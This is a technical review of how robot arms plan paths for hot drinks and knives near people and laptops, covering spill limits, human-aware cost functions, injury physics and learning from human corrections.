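The drawback is that a leaning cup depends on the acceleration continuing as planned. For the example cup, without sloshing, the limits are:

| Lean into the motion | Speeding up, coffee reaches the rear rim at | Braking, coffee reaches the front rim at |
|---|---|---|
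| 0° | 4.9 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² |
| 15° | 8.7 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| 26.6° | 13.1 m/s² | 0 m/s² |

In the last row, the coffee reaches the front rim as soon as the arm stops accelerating. A robot that follows its plan tilts the cup back in time, but an unexpected stop may leave no time to do so. Leaning the cup therefore seems best suited to fast work away from people. Near people, I expect slow motion with a nearly upright cup to be safer, because it leaves room for error in both directions.

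The middle row also applies to a cup that accidentally leans the wrong way. If a rule allows 15 degrees of tilt in any direction, the safe acceleration in the worst case is only 2.0 m/s², so a designer has to choose the tilt and acceleration limits together.

### SFRRT*: a sampler and a spill classifier

In a crowded space, a robot may have to tilt a container to get it past obstacles. *Clutter-Aware Spill-Free Liquid Transport via Learned Dynamics* (Abderezaei, Pasricha and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner for this problem, Spill-Free RRT* (SFRRT*). It first finds a path and then sets the robot's speed along it.

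To find a path, the planner calculates how far the container can tilt at rest without spilling, given its shape and how full it is. The researchers approximate each container as a cone with its tip cut off and use the fact that tilting doesn't change the amount of liquid. A wine glass that is 80% full can tilt by 39 degrees, and one that is 30% full by 65 degrees. The sampler draws only orientations within the limit, and RRT* connects them into a collision-free path.

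To time the motion, the planner uses a neural network that predicts whether a trajectory will cause a spill. The network's inputs are the container's position and orientation over time, its dimensions and its fill level. The researchers collected 700 trajectories, 655 from people and 45 from a robot, and trained the network on three quarters of them. It classified 94% of the validation trajectories correctly. The planner starts with the highest jerk the arm allows and halves it until the network predicts no spill.

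On a real arm, 29 of 30 runs finished without a spill or collision. The one failure involved a glass that was 70% full and could tilt by only 35 degrees, the smallest limit in the tests. In two of the tasks, the full planner succeeded in all ten runs. Success fell to one of ten when the sampler ignored the tilt limit, and to two of ten when the planner picked the jerk at random from values the network had previously chosen.

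The network is wrong 6% of the time, so the method can't guarantee spill-free trajectories, although Abderezaei and colleagues write that it does. The loop also stops at the first trajectory the network approves, so every dangerous trajectory it checks is another chance for a false approval. The network was right in 11 of 12 cases for a beaker and a graduated cylinder, but in only 8 of 12 for a round-bottomed flask, whose shape was unfamiliar.

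### Spill-free transport in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has moved to walking robots and learned controllers. *Hold My Beer* (2025) describes a humanoid that carried an almost full cup of water while walking. When someone pushed the robot, its upper body moved to keep the hand steady.

In *Fetch My Beer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot entirely on simulated examples. They discarded any example in which the cup tilted more than 15 degrees, then simulated the liquid in the rest as a second filter, because liquid can slosh badly even in a nearly upright cup. Without the two filters, success on unfamiliar cups and scenes fell from 70% to 54%.

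Li and colleagues compared their controller, which predicts a target pose and then generates a smooth movement towards it, with π0.5, a general-purpose VLA trained on the same examples. In 30 attempts each with a real arm, their controller succeeded 22 times and π0.5 succeeded 11 times. In the successful runs, the cup's largest tilt averaged 4.0 degrees with their controller and 10.6 with π0.5. These results don't give the spill rate, because a failure could also be a missed grasp and a successful run could still lose up to 5% of the liquid. For a 250 ml coffee, that is about 12 ml, which could ruin a keyboard.

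Most planners still ignore the liquid. In *Knowing What You Carry*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle operating near its rollover limit while carrying a partly filled water tank. A planner that treated the water as a solid block chose an unsafe plan in 9 of 60 decisions where a safe one was available. Their own planner, which uses the vehicle's recent motion to estimate how the water is moving, never did. With a wider tank, in which ordinary manoeuvres make the water slosh more, the solid-block planner made 27 unsafe choices and theirs made 11.

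A cup carried by a robot arm is much smaller, but the same problem can occur. Zhu and colleagues note that robots usually plan as if the liquid were at rest. If an arm has just lifted a cup, the coffee may still be moving when the next step begins, and a trajectory that would be safe if the coffee started at rest could spill it. Waiting for the coffee to settle would be a simple remedy, but it would slow the robot somewhat.

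Spill-free transport works well in laboratory tests with known containers, but the evidence comes from tens of runs on real arms. The best learned controller discussed here still failed in 8 of 30 runs. Hynninen and Kyrki add that ordinary coffee and beer mugs often have shapes that the standard slosh models don't fit.

### If the grip slips or someone bumps the arm

Acceleration limits apply only to the movements the robot commands. A person who bumps the arm can easily accelerate the cup beyond them, and a tilt limit doesn't help once the cup has slipped out of the gripper. The robot therefore still needs a route that keeps the cup away from the laptop.

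The faster the arm moves, the wider that route has to be. A cup that slips from the gripper 30 cm above the table takes about a quarter of a second to fall. If the arm was moving at 0.5 m/s, the cup lands about 12 cm past the point where it slipped, so it could hit a laptop in the arm's path even if the arm was still outside the 10 cm margin. At half the speed, the cup would land about 6 cm past that point.

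## Planning motion near people

Unlike the laptop on a desk, the person using it may move while the robot arm is moving, for example by leaning forward, reaching for a pen or standing up. *Human-aware motion planning* scores a path by its effect on nearby people, such as how close the arm comes to them and whether they can see it. Most of these planners treat an arm holding a kettle the same as an empty one.

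### Distance, visibility and comfort

*Supervision and Motion Planning for a Mobile Manipulator Interacting with Humans* (Sisbot, Clodic and colleagues, 2008) describes an early example of planning motion near people, in which a robot named Jido hands someone a bottle. The planner first chooses where the person will take the bottle, then finds a path for the bottle to that point, and finally works out how the arm must move to carry the bottle along the path.

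Three costs determine the handover point. The safety cost falls with distance from the person, and the visibility cost is the effort of turning the head and body to see the point. The third, arm comfort, combines how far the person's joints would have to move with the energy needed to hold the arm up. The costs can also take account of whether the person is sitting and which hand they prefer. For the path itself, the planner drops arm comfort and gives each cell of a three-dimensional grid a cost:

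path cost = α₁ × safety + α₂ × visibility

The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much each part matters, and the search finds the path with the lowest total. The planner treats the bottle as a free-flying object and has no term for what the object is, so it would choose the same path for an open kettle of the same size.

Jim Mainprice and colleagues extended this approach to cluttered rooms in *Planning human-aware motions using a sampling-based costmap planner* (2011). They searched with T-RRT, which grows its tree mostly through low-cost space, and then improved the path locally.

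Jain, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization*, give formulas for a person who is moving. Their planner, CoMOTO, observes the person for one second and predicts the rest of the movement. For each pair of a human joint and a robot joint, at each moment, the distance cost is:

1 / (**d**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ **d**)

Here **d** is the vector between the robot joint and the predicted position of the human joint, and Σ is a matrix describing the uncertainty of the prediction. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, with standard deviation σ, the cost is σ²/*d*². Halving the distance or doubling σ quadruples the cost.

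The visibility cost at each moment is:

angle(object, head, robot hand) / σ_head

The angle is measured at the person's head, between the object they are working on and the robot's hand. σ_head is the uncertainty of the head's predicted position. When σ_head is large, the distance cost rises and the visibility cost falls, so the arm tends to keep away from the person even if that makes it harder for them to see.

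In the coffee example, if the person is typing, the cup is most visible on the line from their eyes to the keyboard. The visibility cost therefore favors paths that carry the coffee over the laptop or in front of the person's chest, and only a larger hazard cost would prevent this.

CoMOTO adds these two costs to three others, which penalize motion whose goal is hard to guess, departures from the usual trajectory, and jerky movement. The designers chose the weights by trial and tested the planner in simulation with five recorded human movements per task. In each cell below, the first number is for an ordinary trajectory and the second is for CoMOTO.

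| Task | Share of trajectory over 20 cm from the person (%) | Share with the robot's hand in view (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person stays still | 83.3 → 94.8 | 65.6 → 79.6 |
| Both reach for distant objects | 74.6 → 94.8 | 57.9 → 70.0 |
| Both reach for objects close together | 51.5 → 62.2 | 100 → 100 |

In the last task, even the better trajectory had the robot within 20 cm of the person for 38% of the motion. A chef's knife is about 20 cm long, so the tip of one held by the robot could have touched the person. *Fast Anticipatory Motion Planning for Close-Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) keeps the same visibility cost and a very similar distance cost, again based on joints and the end effector.

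### Avoiding the space a person uses

People who repeat a task tend to reach through the same parts of the workspace. *Considering Avoidance and Consistency in Motion Planning for Human-Robot Manipulation* (Hayne, Luo and Berenson, 2016) compares these regions to aircraft lanes. Its method divides the workspace into voxels and counts how often the person's body occupies each one. The planner penalizes paths through busy voxels but doesn't forbid them, because the person isn't always there.

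The raw counts would give too much weight to places where people stand still. If someone's torso has occupied one voxel 1,000 times and their hand has passed through another 10 times, the hand's voxel gets 1% of the highest value. Hayne and colleagues use the logarithms of the counts, which raises the hand's share to about 35%. A second cost favors paths the robot has used before for the same task, so that the person can learn what to expect.

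In one test, 11 people worked opposite a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The participants had to place two small stands on targets, each with a ping-pong ball balanced on top, while the robot reached into the same area. Each person did 20 trials with each planner.

| Planner | Failed trials, of 220 | Task time (s) | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same straight joint-space path every time | 31 | 6.94 | 4 ms |
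| Avoids the person's lanes | 15 | 6.62 | 6.8 s |
| Avoids lanes and repeats its own paths | 9 | 6.71 | 15.4 s |

Failures fell by about 70% between the first planner and the last. Differences in task time were small compared with the spread between trials. Avoidance alone sometimes produced movements that startled or confused people, who then lost the ball. But repetition alone was worse, since the most predictable planner had the most failures. Someone carrying their own full cup past a robot might benefit in the same way.

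Zhao and Pan use a similar map in *Considering Human Behavior in Motion Planning for Smooth Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) and add a separate map for obstacles.

Unlike a record of past positions, a prediction model can alert the planner when somebody is about to do something new, within the limits of its training data. CoMOTO's model learned from 100 recordings of people reaching and 100 of people holding still. The recordings cover only the right arm, and the software places the head and the rest of the body at fixed offsets from it. The model can predict that a hand will cross the cup's path, but it has no data on how a head moves when someone leans over a keyboard.

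### Paths that avoid a slowdown

Safety standards require many robots to slow down or stop when a person comes close. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, turn this slowdown into a path cost. They start from the standard formula for the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop in time:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T* + *v*/*a*) + *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *C*

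Here *v* is the robot's speed towards the person, *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, *T* is the robot's reaction time, *a* is its braking deceleration and *C* is a margin for measurement errors. If *T* is 0.1 s, *a* is 5 m/s² and *C* is 10 cm, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s needs 17.5 cm of separation if the person keeps still, and 37.5 cm if they lean towards it at 1 m/s. For planning, Faroni and colleagues set the person's speed to zero because it is hard to predict, and rely on a separate safety module to slow the arm during the movement.

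The planner estimates how much such slowdowns would add to the travel time for each part of a path. If the person's future position is uncertain, it averages over the possibilities. For example, there might be a 20% chance that the person is in a spot that would triple the travel time and, if not, a 60% chance that they are in another spot that would make it 1.5 times as long. The expected factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 1, or 1.64. A detour with no slowdown is worth taking if it adds less than 64% to the travel time.

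In simulations with a three-joint arm, this planner's paths were 30% longer than the shortest ones but took 19% less time. When the person could move, accounting for the uncertainty raised the success rate from 86% to 93%.

Faroni and colleagues then had ten people assemble parts beside a real arm that moved 16 objects. Each person worked once with each planner, in random order, without being told which was running. With the human-aware planner, the robot took 135 seconds, compared with 166 for the shortest-path planner, and its average distance from the person rose from 0.96 to 1.07 m. The people's working time didn't change significantly. But to save computing time, this version penalized the person's presence only at the end point of each movement. The gains therefore came largely from picking up and putting down objects in a better order and at better spots, and a carried cup could still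 have passed close to someone on the way.

Even the full version of the planner mostly minimises time, so it will carry a kettle slowly over someone's lap if that takes three seconds and going around takes four.

### Which planners consider what the robot holds

Some planners distinguish between kinds of obstacle. *Semantic-Aware Obstacle Tracking and Avoidance for Ceiling-Mounted Healthcare Robots* (Masannek, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves an X-ray tube around a room and slows down inside safety zones. The zone is 1.4 m for a person and 0.3 m for a wheelchair, walking frame or equipment stand. The robot kept 1.38 m from a standing person when it had space, but came within 0.43 m of people when it had to position the tube over a patient. The second path was slightly shorter but took 31 seconds, compared with 20 for the first. The tests used static scenes, with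 three runs each.

This robot always carries the same tube, so its margin doesn't need to change with the load. A kitchen robot would need a table that sets the margin according to both the person or thing nearby and the object in the gripper.

*Being safe around the robot* presents a planner, also based on T-RRT, that does consider the held object. It penalizes paths that expose sharp edges or other dangerous parts directly to a person, so the arm can turn a knife away as it moves.

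| Planner | What it charges for near a person | Does the held object change the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Sisbot and colleagues | Closeness and poor visibility | No |
| CoMOTO | Closeness, poor visibility and unclear goals | No |
| Hayne and colleagues | Entering space the person often uses | No |
| Faroni and colleagues | Expected slowdowns | No |
| Masannek and colleagues | Slower travel inside a zone set by obstacle type | No |
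| *Being safe around the robot* | Sharp parts exposed to the person | Yes |

### Scalds and stab wounds

Hot water causes third-degree burns in most adults after about five minutes at 49 °C, 30 seconds at 54 °C, six seconds at 60 °C and two seconds at 66 °C, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's advice on tap water. People often drink coffee hotter than 66 °C. A splash cools as it spreads, but wet clothes hold the heat against the skin, and few people can take them off within two seconds.

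A robot carrying coffee hot enough to burn has to make sure that a spill would miss the person. Slowing down makes a spill less likely and reduces how far the coffee travels horizontally as it falls, but doesn't make the burn milder. At 0.5 m/s, coffee that falls 45 cm onto someone's lap lands about 15 cm beyond the point where it spilled, and coffee that falls 75 cm lands about 20 cm beyond it. The robot should therefore carry hot drinks low and to one side of the person. It could carry a cup that has cooled to 45 °C closer to them.

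Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center mounted sharp tools such as knives, scissors and a screwdriver on a robot arm and drove them into pig tissue. The tools could cause deep wounds, but the wounds were much shallower when a system detected the contact and stopped the arm.

The stopping formula gives a rough estimate of how far the arm travels after the tip touches the skin. With the same reaction time and braking as before, the distance is 7.5 cm at 0.5 m/s, about 3 cm at 0.25 m/s and about 1 cm at 0.1 m/s. Real tissue would resist the blade somewhat, and fast contact detection would shorten the reaction time. But a centimetre is enough to injure an eye, so even a slow-moving arm has to keep the blade away from a person's face.

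### Changing the margin with the load

Like OMPL's clearance objective, a pure distance cost ignores direction, so a planner may even lift a cup over someone's head to gain distance.

The calculations above suggest different rules for different loads. The values below are for an arm moving at 0.5 m/s near a person who keeps still, with the same 10 cm margin used around the laptop.

| Held object | Distance | Height | Direction |
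|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | Ordinary collision margin | Any | Any |
| Hot coffee | 25 cm when moving towards the person, 10 cm when passing beside them | Low, and never above the head, arms or lap | Cup upright |
| Chef's knife | 18 cm on every side, measured from the blade | Below the face | Tip and edge pointing away |

If a knife sticks out 20 cm beyond the gripper, a person 18 cm straight ahead of the tip is 38 cm from the gripper. Faroni and colleagues' method takes a list of points on the robot, so a programmer could add the tip to that list whenever the arm picks up a knife. The rule for coffee needs more than an extra point, because the danger depends on whether the coffee is higher than the person.

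### A zone that follows the person

The keep-out region above a laptop can stay fixed while the arm moves, but the one above a person has to move with their head, arms and lap. If the software builds that region only once, while the person is sitting back, the arm can still pass over the keyboard when they lean forward.

Even a zone that follows the person lags behind them. Masannek and colleagues' system took about 0.28 seconds to turn a camera image into a tracked obstacle. If someone leans forward at 0.6 m/s, their head moves about 17 cm in that time, more than a 10 cm margin allows. The zone therefore has to be wider in the direction the person is moving, by roughly their speed times the delay. Planning time adds to the delay, so planners that need seconds, like those Hayne and colleagues tested in 2016, would be far too slow for this.

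An exclusion zone can also cover where a person is predicted to move, but it grows as the prediction extends further ahead. In two seconds, a seated person can put their head or hands almost anywhere within reach, and a zone covering all those places would put most of the table off limits. It seems more practical to forbid the space above where the body is now and where it will probably be in the next few tenths of a second, and to put a soft penalty on the rest. The robot then has to update its path as it moves. The MARSHA planner in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does this when people move unexpectedly.

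### Distances and speeds that people prefer

People's sense of danger depends on what the robot is holding. In *A Database for Kitchen Objects*, Leusmann, Oechsner and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people to rate the danger of kitchen objects from 0 to 100, covering 153 objects in total. Ratings were about 16 points higher when participants imagined a robot using the object next to them than when they imagined using it themselves.

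In *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers*, Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025) used these ratings in an experiment with 48 people in a laboratory kitchen. An arm on a ceiling rail brought each participant nine objects, from a sponge to a chef's knife, and also approached with an empty gripper. Participants could adjust the speed and stopping distance after each approach until they felt most comfortable. Both preferences varied linearly with the object's danger rating, so a designer could use the rating to choose a starting speed and distance.

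But these ratings don't measure injury. The chef's knife scored 70.8, the coffee cup 34.7 and the sponge 7.4. The survey asked about a cup as a type of object, not about one full of coffee at 70 °C. A robot that relied on the score alone would probably take too little care with a hot drink. The experiment also involved handovers, in which people want the object to reach them. They might prefer more distance from a knife that is only passing by.

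People don't always feel more comfortable when a robot moves more slowly. Oechsner and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a robot passed people at speeds from 35 to 170 cm/s. At a distance of 60 cm, people needed the slowest speed to feel comfortable, but at 80 cm or more they preferred 80 cm/s. The researchers attributed the discomfort at the slowest speed to waiting. Beck and Kugi (2022), in the review *Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, report that delays before the robot's turn also make shared work feel less fluent. Faroni and colleagues cite studies in which human-aware planning improved fluency and workers' satisfaction, so a robot can keep clear of people without being annoying to work with.

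### What wide margins cost

A wide margin can prevent the robot from finishing its task. When Faroni and colleagues raised the margin *C* from 0.2 to 0.5 m in simulation, their planner's success rate fell from 98.5% to 82.9%, and the shortest-path planner's fell from 90.1% to 67.5%. Even a small margin can block a task. In the CoMOTO tests, one comparison method stopped the arm within 6 cm of the person and sometimes couldn't finish when the robot and the person were reaching for nearby objects. An earlier version of Masannek and colleagues' system enforced its margins strictly and often closed narrow gaps that the robot could have used, so they made the robot slow down instead.

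Detours can also mislead people. Beck and Kugi distinguish *legible* motion, which lets an observer guess the goal early, from *predictable* motion, which an observer expects once they know the goal. If the robot swings the cup wide around the laptop on the person's side of the table, the person may think the robot is handing them the cup and reach for it. When people already know where the cup is going, a familiar path is probably better than an exaggerated one.

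Letting the robot choose among several end points can ease the conflict. In another simulation, Faroni and colleagues gave the planner 20 acceptable goals instead of one, and it could often pick a goal that kept the arm away from the person. As a result, its paths took about half the time of the shortest-path planner's, despite being 87% longer, and 99% of runs succeeded. The instruction "Move the cup to the table" allows this choice, since the far end of the table is clear.

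## Learning from people which paths are acceptable

The planners described so far need numbers from a designer, such as the value of *k* for a laptop or the margin around a knife. Few people could choose *k* for their own kitchen, but most could watch a robot carry coffee along two paths and pick the better one. Since the early 2010s, researchers have used such judgements to calculate the weights.

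Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) argue in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* that it is very hard for people to demonstrate the right path with a many-jointed arm, because they have to set the posture of the whole arm at every moment. They compare this to web search, where users can't name the best page but can easily click on a better result.

### Small improvements to a proposed path

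Jain, Wojcik and colleagues taught a two-armed robot named Baxter to move goods at a grocery checkout. The robot gives each path a score:

score = **w** · **φ**

Here **φ** is a list of *features*, numbers that describe the path, and **w** holds one weight for each feature. The score is the sum of each feature times its weight, and the robot takes the path with the highest score.

Many of the features depend on yes-or-no labels for each object, such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. When the carried object comes near another object or passes above it, the program records the distance in three directions and whether the other object is underneath. Each pair of labels has its own weights, so a correction about water near a laptop also changes how the robot carries soup past a television. Another 75 features cover the arm's posture, the tilt and shaking of the carried object,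 and its distance from surrounding surfaces.

The robot learns in a loop:

1. A sampling-based planner generates a varied set of paths, and the program ranks them by their current scores.
2. The user watches the top paths in a simulator, then either picks a better one than the robot's first choice or moves a bad waypoint by hand.
3. The program adds the difference between the two paths' features to the weights:

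**w** ← **w** + **φ**(improved path) − **φ**(proposed path)

The earlier cup example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose there are only two features, length and length inside the laptop's region, with starting weights of −1 and 0. The direct path has features (0.80, 0.54) and the detour (1.05, 0), so the robot proposes the direct path. When the user picks the detour instead, the weights become −1 + 0.25 = −0.75 for length and 0 − 0.54 = −0.54 for the laptop. The direct path now scores −0.89 and the detour −0.79, so the robot takes the detour next time. The ratio of the two weights is now *k* = 0.72, above the threshold of 0.46, and the user didn't have to choose a value for it.

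The method also has a guarantee about *regret*, the gap between the best path and the proposed one, measured by the user's own score, which the robot doesn't know. If each correction closes at least a fixed share of that gap, the bound on average regret falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of corrections, so four times as many corrections halve it. The bound is twice as high for a user who closes half the gap each time as for one who always supplies the best path. Mistaken corrections add a term that doesn't shrink if the user keeps making them. The proof assumes that some weighted sum of the features matches what the user wants. The guarantee covers only average regret, so the robot may still occasionally propose a dangerous path.

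For the 2016 version, Jain and colleagues added 35 household tasks on a PR2 robot to the 16 checkout tasks. Experts rated 3,400 paths on a scale of 1 to 5. The table below shows the rating of each method's top-ranked path as a share of the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback. "Near people" covers tasks such as moving a knife or hot coffee with somebody close by.

| Method | Household, all | Household, near people | Checkout, all | Checkout, near people |
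|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tree RRT, no preferences | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Preferences written by hand | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Learning that treats every correction as the best path | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Learning from small improvements | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The hand-written preferences barely helped near people, which supports the case for learning them. The methods in the third and fourth rows used the same kind of feedback, so the large gap between their results comes from how each interprets a correction. A user who moves one waypoint usually makes the path only somewhat better, so a program that treats the corrected path as ideal collects contradictory examples.

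Seven people who had not worked on the project then trained the robots themselves, five on the Baxter and two on the PR2. On average, they re-ranked paths about three times and corrected waypoints about twice per task. Training the Baxter took 5.5 minutes per task. In one task, the untrained robot planned to carry a bowl of water over a person, and the path went around the person only after six rounds of feedback. Showing the paths in a simulator first was sensible, because the robot has to propose bad paths to receive corrections.

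### Labels from a crowd

Five minutes per task is acceptable for one household but too slow for collecting preferences across hundreds of rooms. In *PlanIt* (2014), Jain, Das and colleagues put short videos of simulated robots online and asked visitors to mark segments as bad, neutral or good. They collected labels for 2,500 paths in 122 bedrooms and living rooms.

People don't give reasons for their labels. A segment labeled bad might pass between someone and the television and also close behind another person's chair. The program therefore estimates how likely each activity is to explain the label, adjusts a cost map for each activity to fit these estimates, and repeats both steps. The maps have 30 parameters in total. In the map for watching television, costs are highest close to the viewer and much lower near the screen.

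To test the maps, Jain, Das and colleagues measured how often each method ranked the worse of two paths higher. Planners that used only distance from objects did so in 42% to 46% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. The crowd-trained maps, tested on a type of room they had not been trained on, were wrong in 27% of cases in bedrooms and 17% in living rooms. Hand-written rules about interrupting people's activities were wrong in 30% and 23%. With standard errors of 3 to 6 percentage points, the difference between the maps and these rules could be due to chance. Someone who already knows which activities matter can apparently write decent rules, at least for a robot driving around a room.

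Visitors also labelled videos of a robot arm moving a knife near a person. They preferred the knife to point away from the person, and the learned cost was highest near the face. These results agree with the rules based on the physics of stab wounds. However, the published error rates cover only driving, so it is unclear how reliably the knife cost map would separate good paths from bad ones.

### Pushing the arm away from the laptop

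A person who sees a cup heading for a laptop may push the robot's arm aside. Robots built to work near people usually yield like a spring, then return to their planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong weights.

When someone pushes, their program bends the planned path in the direction of the push, keeping its end points fixed. It assumes that the person prefers this bent path, and updates the weights:

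**θ** ← **θ** + α[**Φ**(bent path) − **Φ**(planned path)]

**θ** holds the weights, **Φ** adds up the features along a path, and α sets the size of the step. This is nearly the same rule as Jain and colleagues', although Losey and colleagues derived it from a model in which people choose pushes that improve the path without much effort. The main difference is that the robot replans as soon as the weights change, so a push early in a movement can alter the rest of it.

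In a simulation with a cup of coffee and a laptop, the robot learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections and then followed the desired path unaided. A version that bent its path without updating any weights needed more corrections.

Ten people then tried the method on a real seven-joint arm, teaching it to keep a cup upright, carry it close to the table, and keep it away from a laptop. Learning significantly reduced how hard and how long they pushed, compared with the spring-like controller. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them at 1.7 with the spring-like controller and 5.1 with learning. Their rating of its predictability didn't improve (4.9 and 4.7), and one participant said that after a hard push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode". Losey and colleagues told the participants which path to teach, so the study measures how well people can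 convey a preference but doesn't show which paths they would choose themselves.

A push often changes more than the person intends. Someone who pulls a cup down towards the table may also tilt it, and the robot then learns that tilting is fine. In the cup example, choosing the detour also weakened the penalty on length from −1 to −0.75, though the user had expressed no opinion about length. To prevent this, Losey and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the length weight would stay at −1 and the laptop weight would become −0.54, which is still enough to produce the detour. In a second study, with 12 people, this rule produced better final weights when both the cup's angle and its height needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the angle but made the learned height less accurate.

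A person's pushes may also make sense only when considered together. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. A person who pushes one arm away from an obstacle also brings it closer to the other arm, and a robot that considers this push alone learns to squeeze the bag. The paper's method evaluates the pushes together, and in experiments it outperformed both learning from each push separately and learning only from the final path.

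Robots can also learn from when people correct them. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people. They assumed that a person's opinion of the robot's movement was falling just before the person stepped in. A model trained on those moments forecast corrections well, while one trained on the corrected paths was better at inferring the person's goal. With such forecasts, a robot could perhaps turn away from the laptop before anyone had to touch the robot.

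### Sixty thousand ratings and seven videos

Corrections teach a robot about the objects that people happen to correct it on. A language model can provide some information about almost any pair of objects, but its distance estimates may not match people's. In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) combine the two sources with Bayes' rule, which multiplies a *prior* (what one believes before seeing data) by a *likelihood* (how well the data fit).

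The prior is the probability that two objects are safe together at any distance. ChatGPT listed 338 kinds of object found in kitchens, bedrooms, offices and garages, then rated about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe), giving reasons such as spillage or electrocution. The program stores the ratings in a table and matches each object in the camera's view to the most similar kind in the list.

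The likelihood comes from seven videos, each 30 seconds to two minutes long, in which a person moves objects around other objects in a natural, safe way. A depth camera measures the distance between the objects. From these measurements, a small neural network learns to predict, for each distance *d*, the share of the time that the objects are closer together than *d*. The training needs no examples of unsafe motion, such as moving a knife near a face.

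Chen and colleagues call the product *viability*:

viability = (share of safe handling closer than *d*) × (probability that the pair is safe)

If the prior for a pair were zero, viability would be zero at every distance, and the robot could never carry one object anywhere near the other. The program therefore raises the prior with distance, measured in metres:

adjusted prior = 1 − exp(−0.5*d*) × (1 − prior)

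Suppose the prior for a cup and a laptop is zero. At 30 centimetres, the adjusted prior is 0.14. If a careful person spends 72% of the time within 30 centimetres, viability is 0.72 × 0.14, or 0.10. In the robot experiments, the planner kept the carried object out of any space where viability was below 0.1, so this cup would stay at least 30 centimetres from the laptop. With a prior of zero, the margin is at least 21 centimetres whatever the videos contain, because the adjusted prior is below 0.1 at any shorter distance.

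This margin is the same in every direction. It would stop the robot from putting the cup down 20 centimetres beside the laptop, which is fairly harmless, but allow a path 40 centimetres above the keyboard. The risk fields with separate values for "above" and "beside" suit spills better. The neural network also gives the same output if the two objects swap roles, although carrying a laptop past a cup of coffee is safer than carrying the coffee over the laptop. The measured distances depend partly on where the person picked things up and put them down, so a person could seem cautious just because the table was roomy.

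### Ratings of the robot's paths

Chen and colleagues compared four ways of moving a real robot arm in 16 set-ups. The first used their risk field with an ordinary trajectory optimiser. The second and third were Diffusion Policy and GR00T (a VLA), both learned policies that turn camera images directly into movement. In the fourth, a person steered the arm by remote control. Fourteen people rated how risky the resulting paths were, giving 224 ratings per method.

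| Method | Top rating | One of the top two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Risk field and optimiser | 134 | 196 |
| Person steering remotely | 62 | 191 |
| Diffusion Policy | 14 | 29 |
| GR00T | 13 | 31 |

The risk field got 60% of the possible top ratings, and the person got 28%. They got almost the same number of top-two ratings, so raters generally considered both better than the learned policies. Across all four paths, the top ratings add up to 223 and the top-two ratings to 447, almost exactly as they would if each rater had ranked the paths from best to worst. If so, a top rating means that a path looked safer than the other three, but it could still have been too risky.

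The raters may have preferred the risk field's paths to the person's because its detours were wider, since they were asked about risk and not about speed or convenience. Similarity to the person's path doesn't explain the ratings. By a standard measure of the difference between paths, GR00T's paths were about as similar to the person's as the risk field's were, but they got a tenth as many top ratings. A path can probably resemble a careful one for most of its length and still pass too near the object that matters.

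The comparison with the learned policies is uneven. Each policy learned from about 30 remote-controlled demonstrations, collected in roughly an hour, with about one demonstration per pair of objects. The risk field used a similarly small set of videos, plus 60,000 ratings from a language model. The result is good evidence that a designer with an hour of data should use an explicit risk field, but it doesn't show how a policy trained on thousands of careful demonstrations would perform.

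Chen and colleagues also tested whether the field ranks paths as people do. Seventeen people watched five videos of a cup being carried in each of two scenes, a set of shelves and a kitchen, and ranked them by risk. The field correctly picked the safest and riskiest videos in both scenes, while ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 made mistakes. But the language models received only the first and last frame of each video, while the field received 20 frames. In the kitchen, the slower "thinking" versions of both models also chose correctly every time.

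The published scores for the shelves are also slightly inconsistent. The language models got credit for the safest choice when they picked the shelf with a notepad. The field also got credit, although it rated the stationery shelf as slightly safer, at 0.450 against 0.482 for the notepad shelf. If the notepad shelf is the right answer, the field made three correct choices out of four. With only two scenes, the test can't settle whether the field matches human judgement better than a language model does.

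### Features missing from the model

In Losey and colleagues' laptop task, the robot had two features, path length and closeness to the laptop. It had to learn how much closeness to the laptop mattered, but the feature itself was already built in. Without that feature, the same push would have changed the weight of another feature, or no weight at all.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes an earlier method, FERL, in which a robot learns a new feature from examples. A person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as above the laptop, to one where it is weak, and a neural network then learns a value that falls along the path. But the arm's distance from the table's edge and from every other object changes at the same time, and any of these changes could explain the example.

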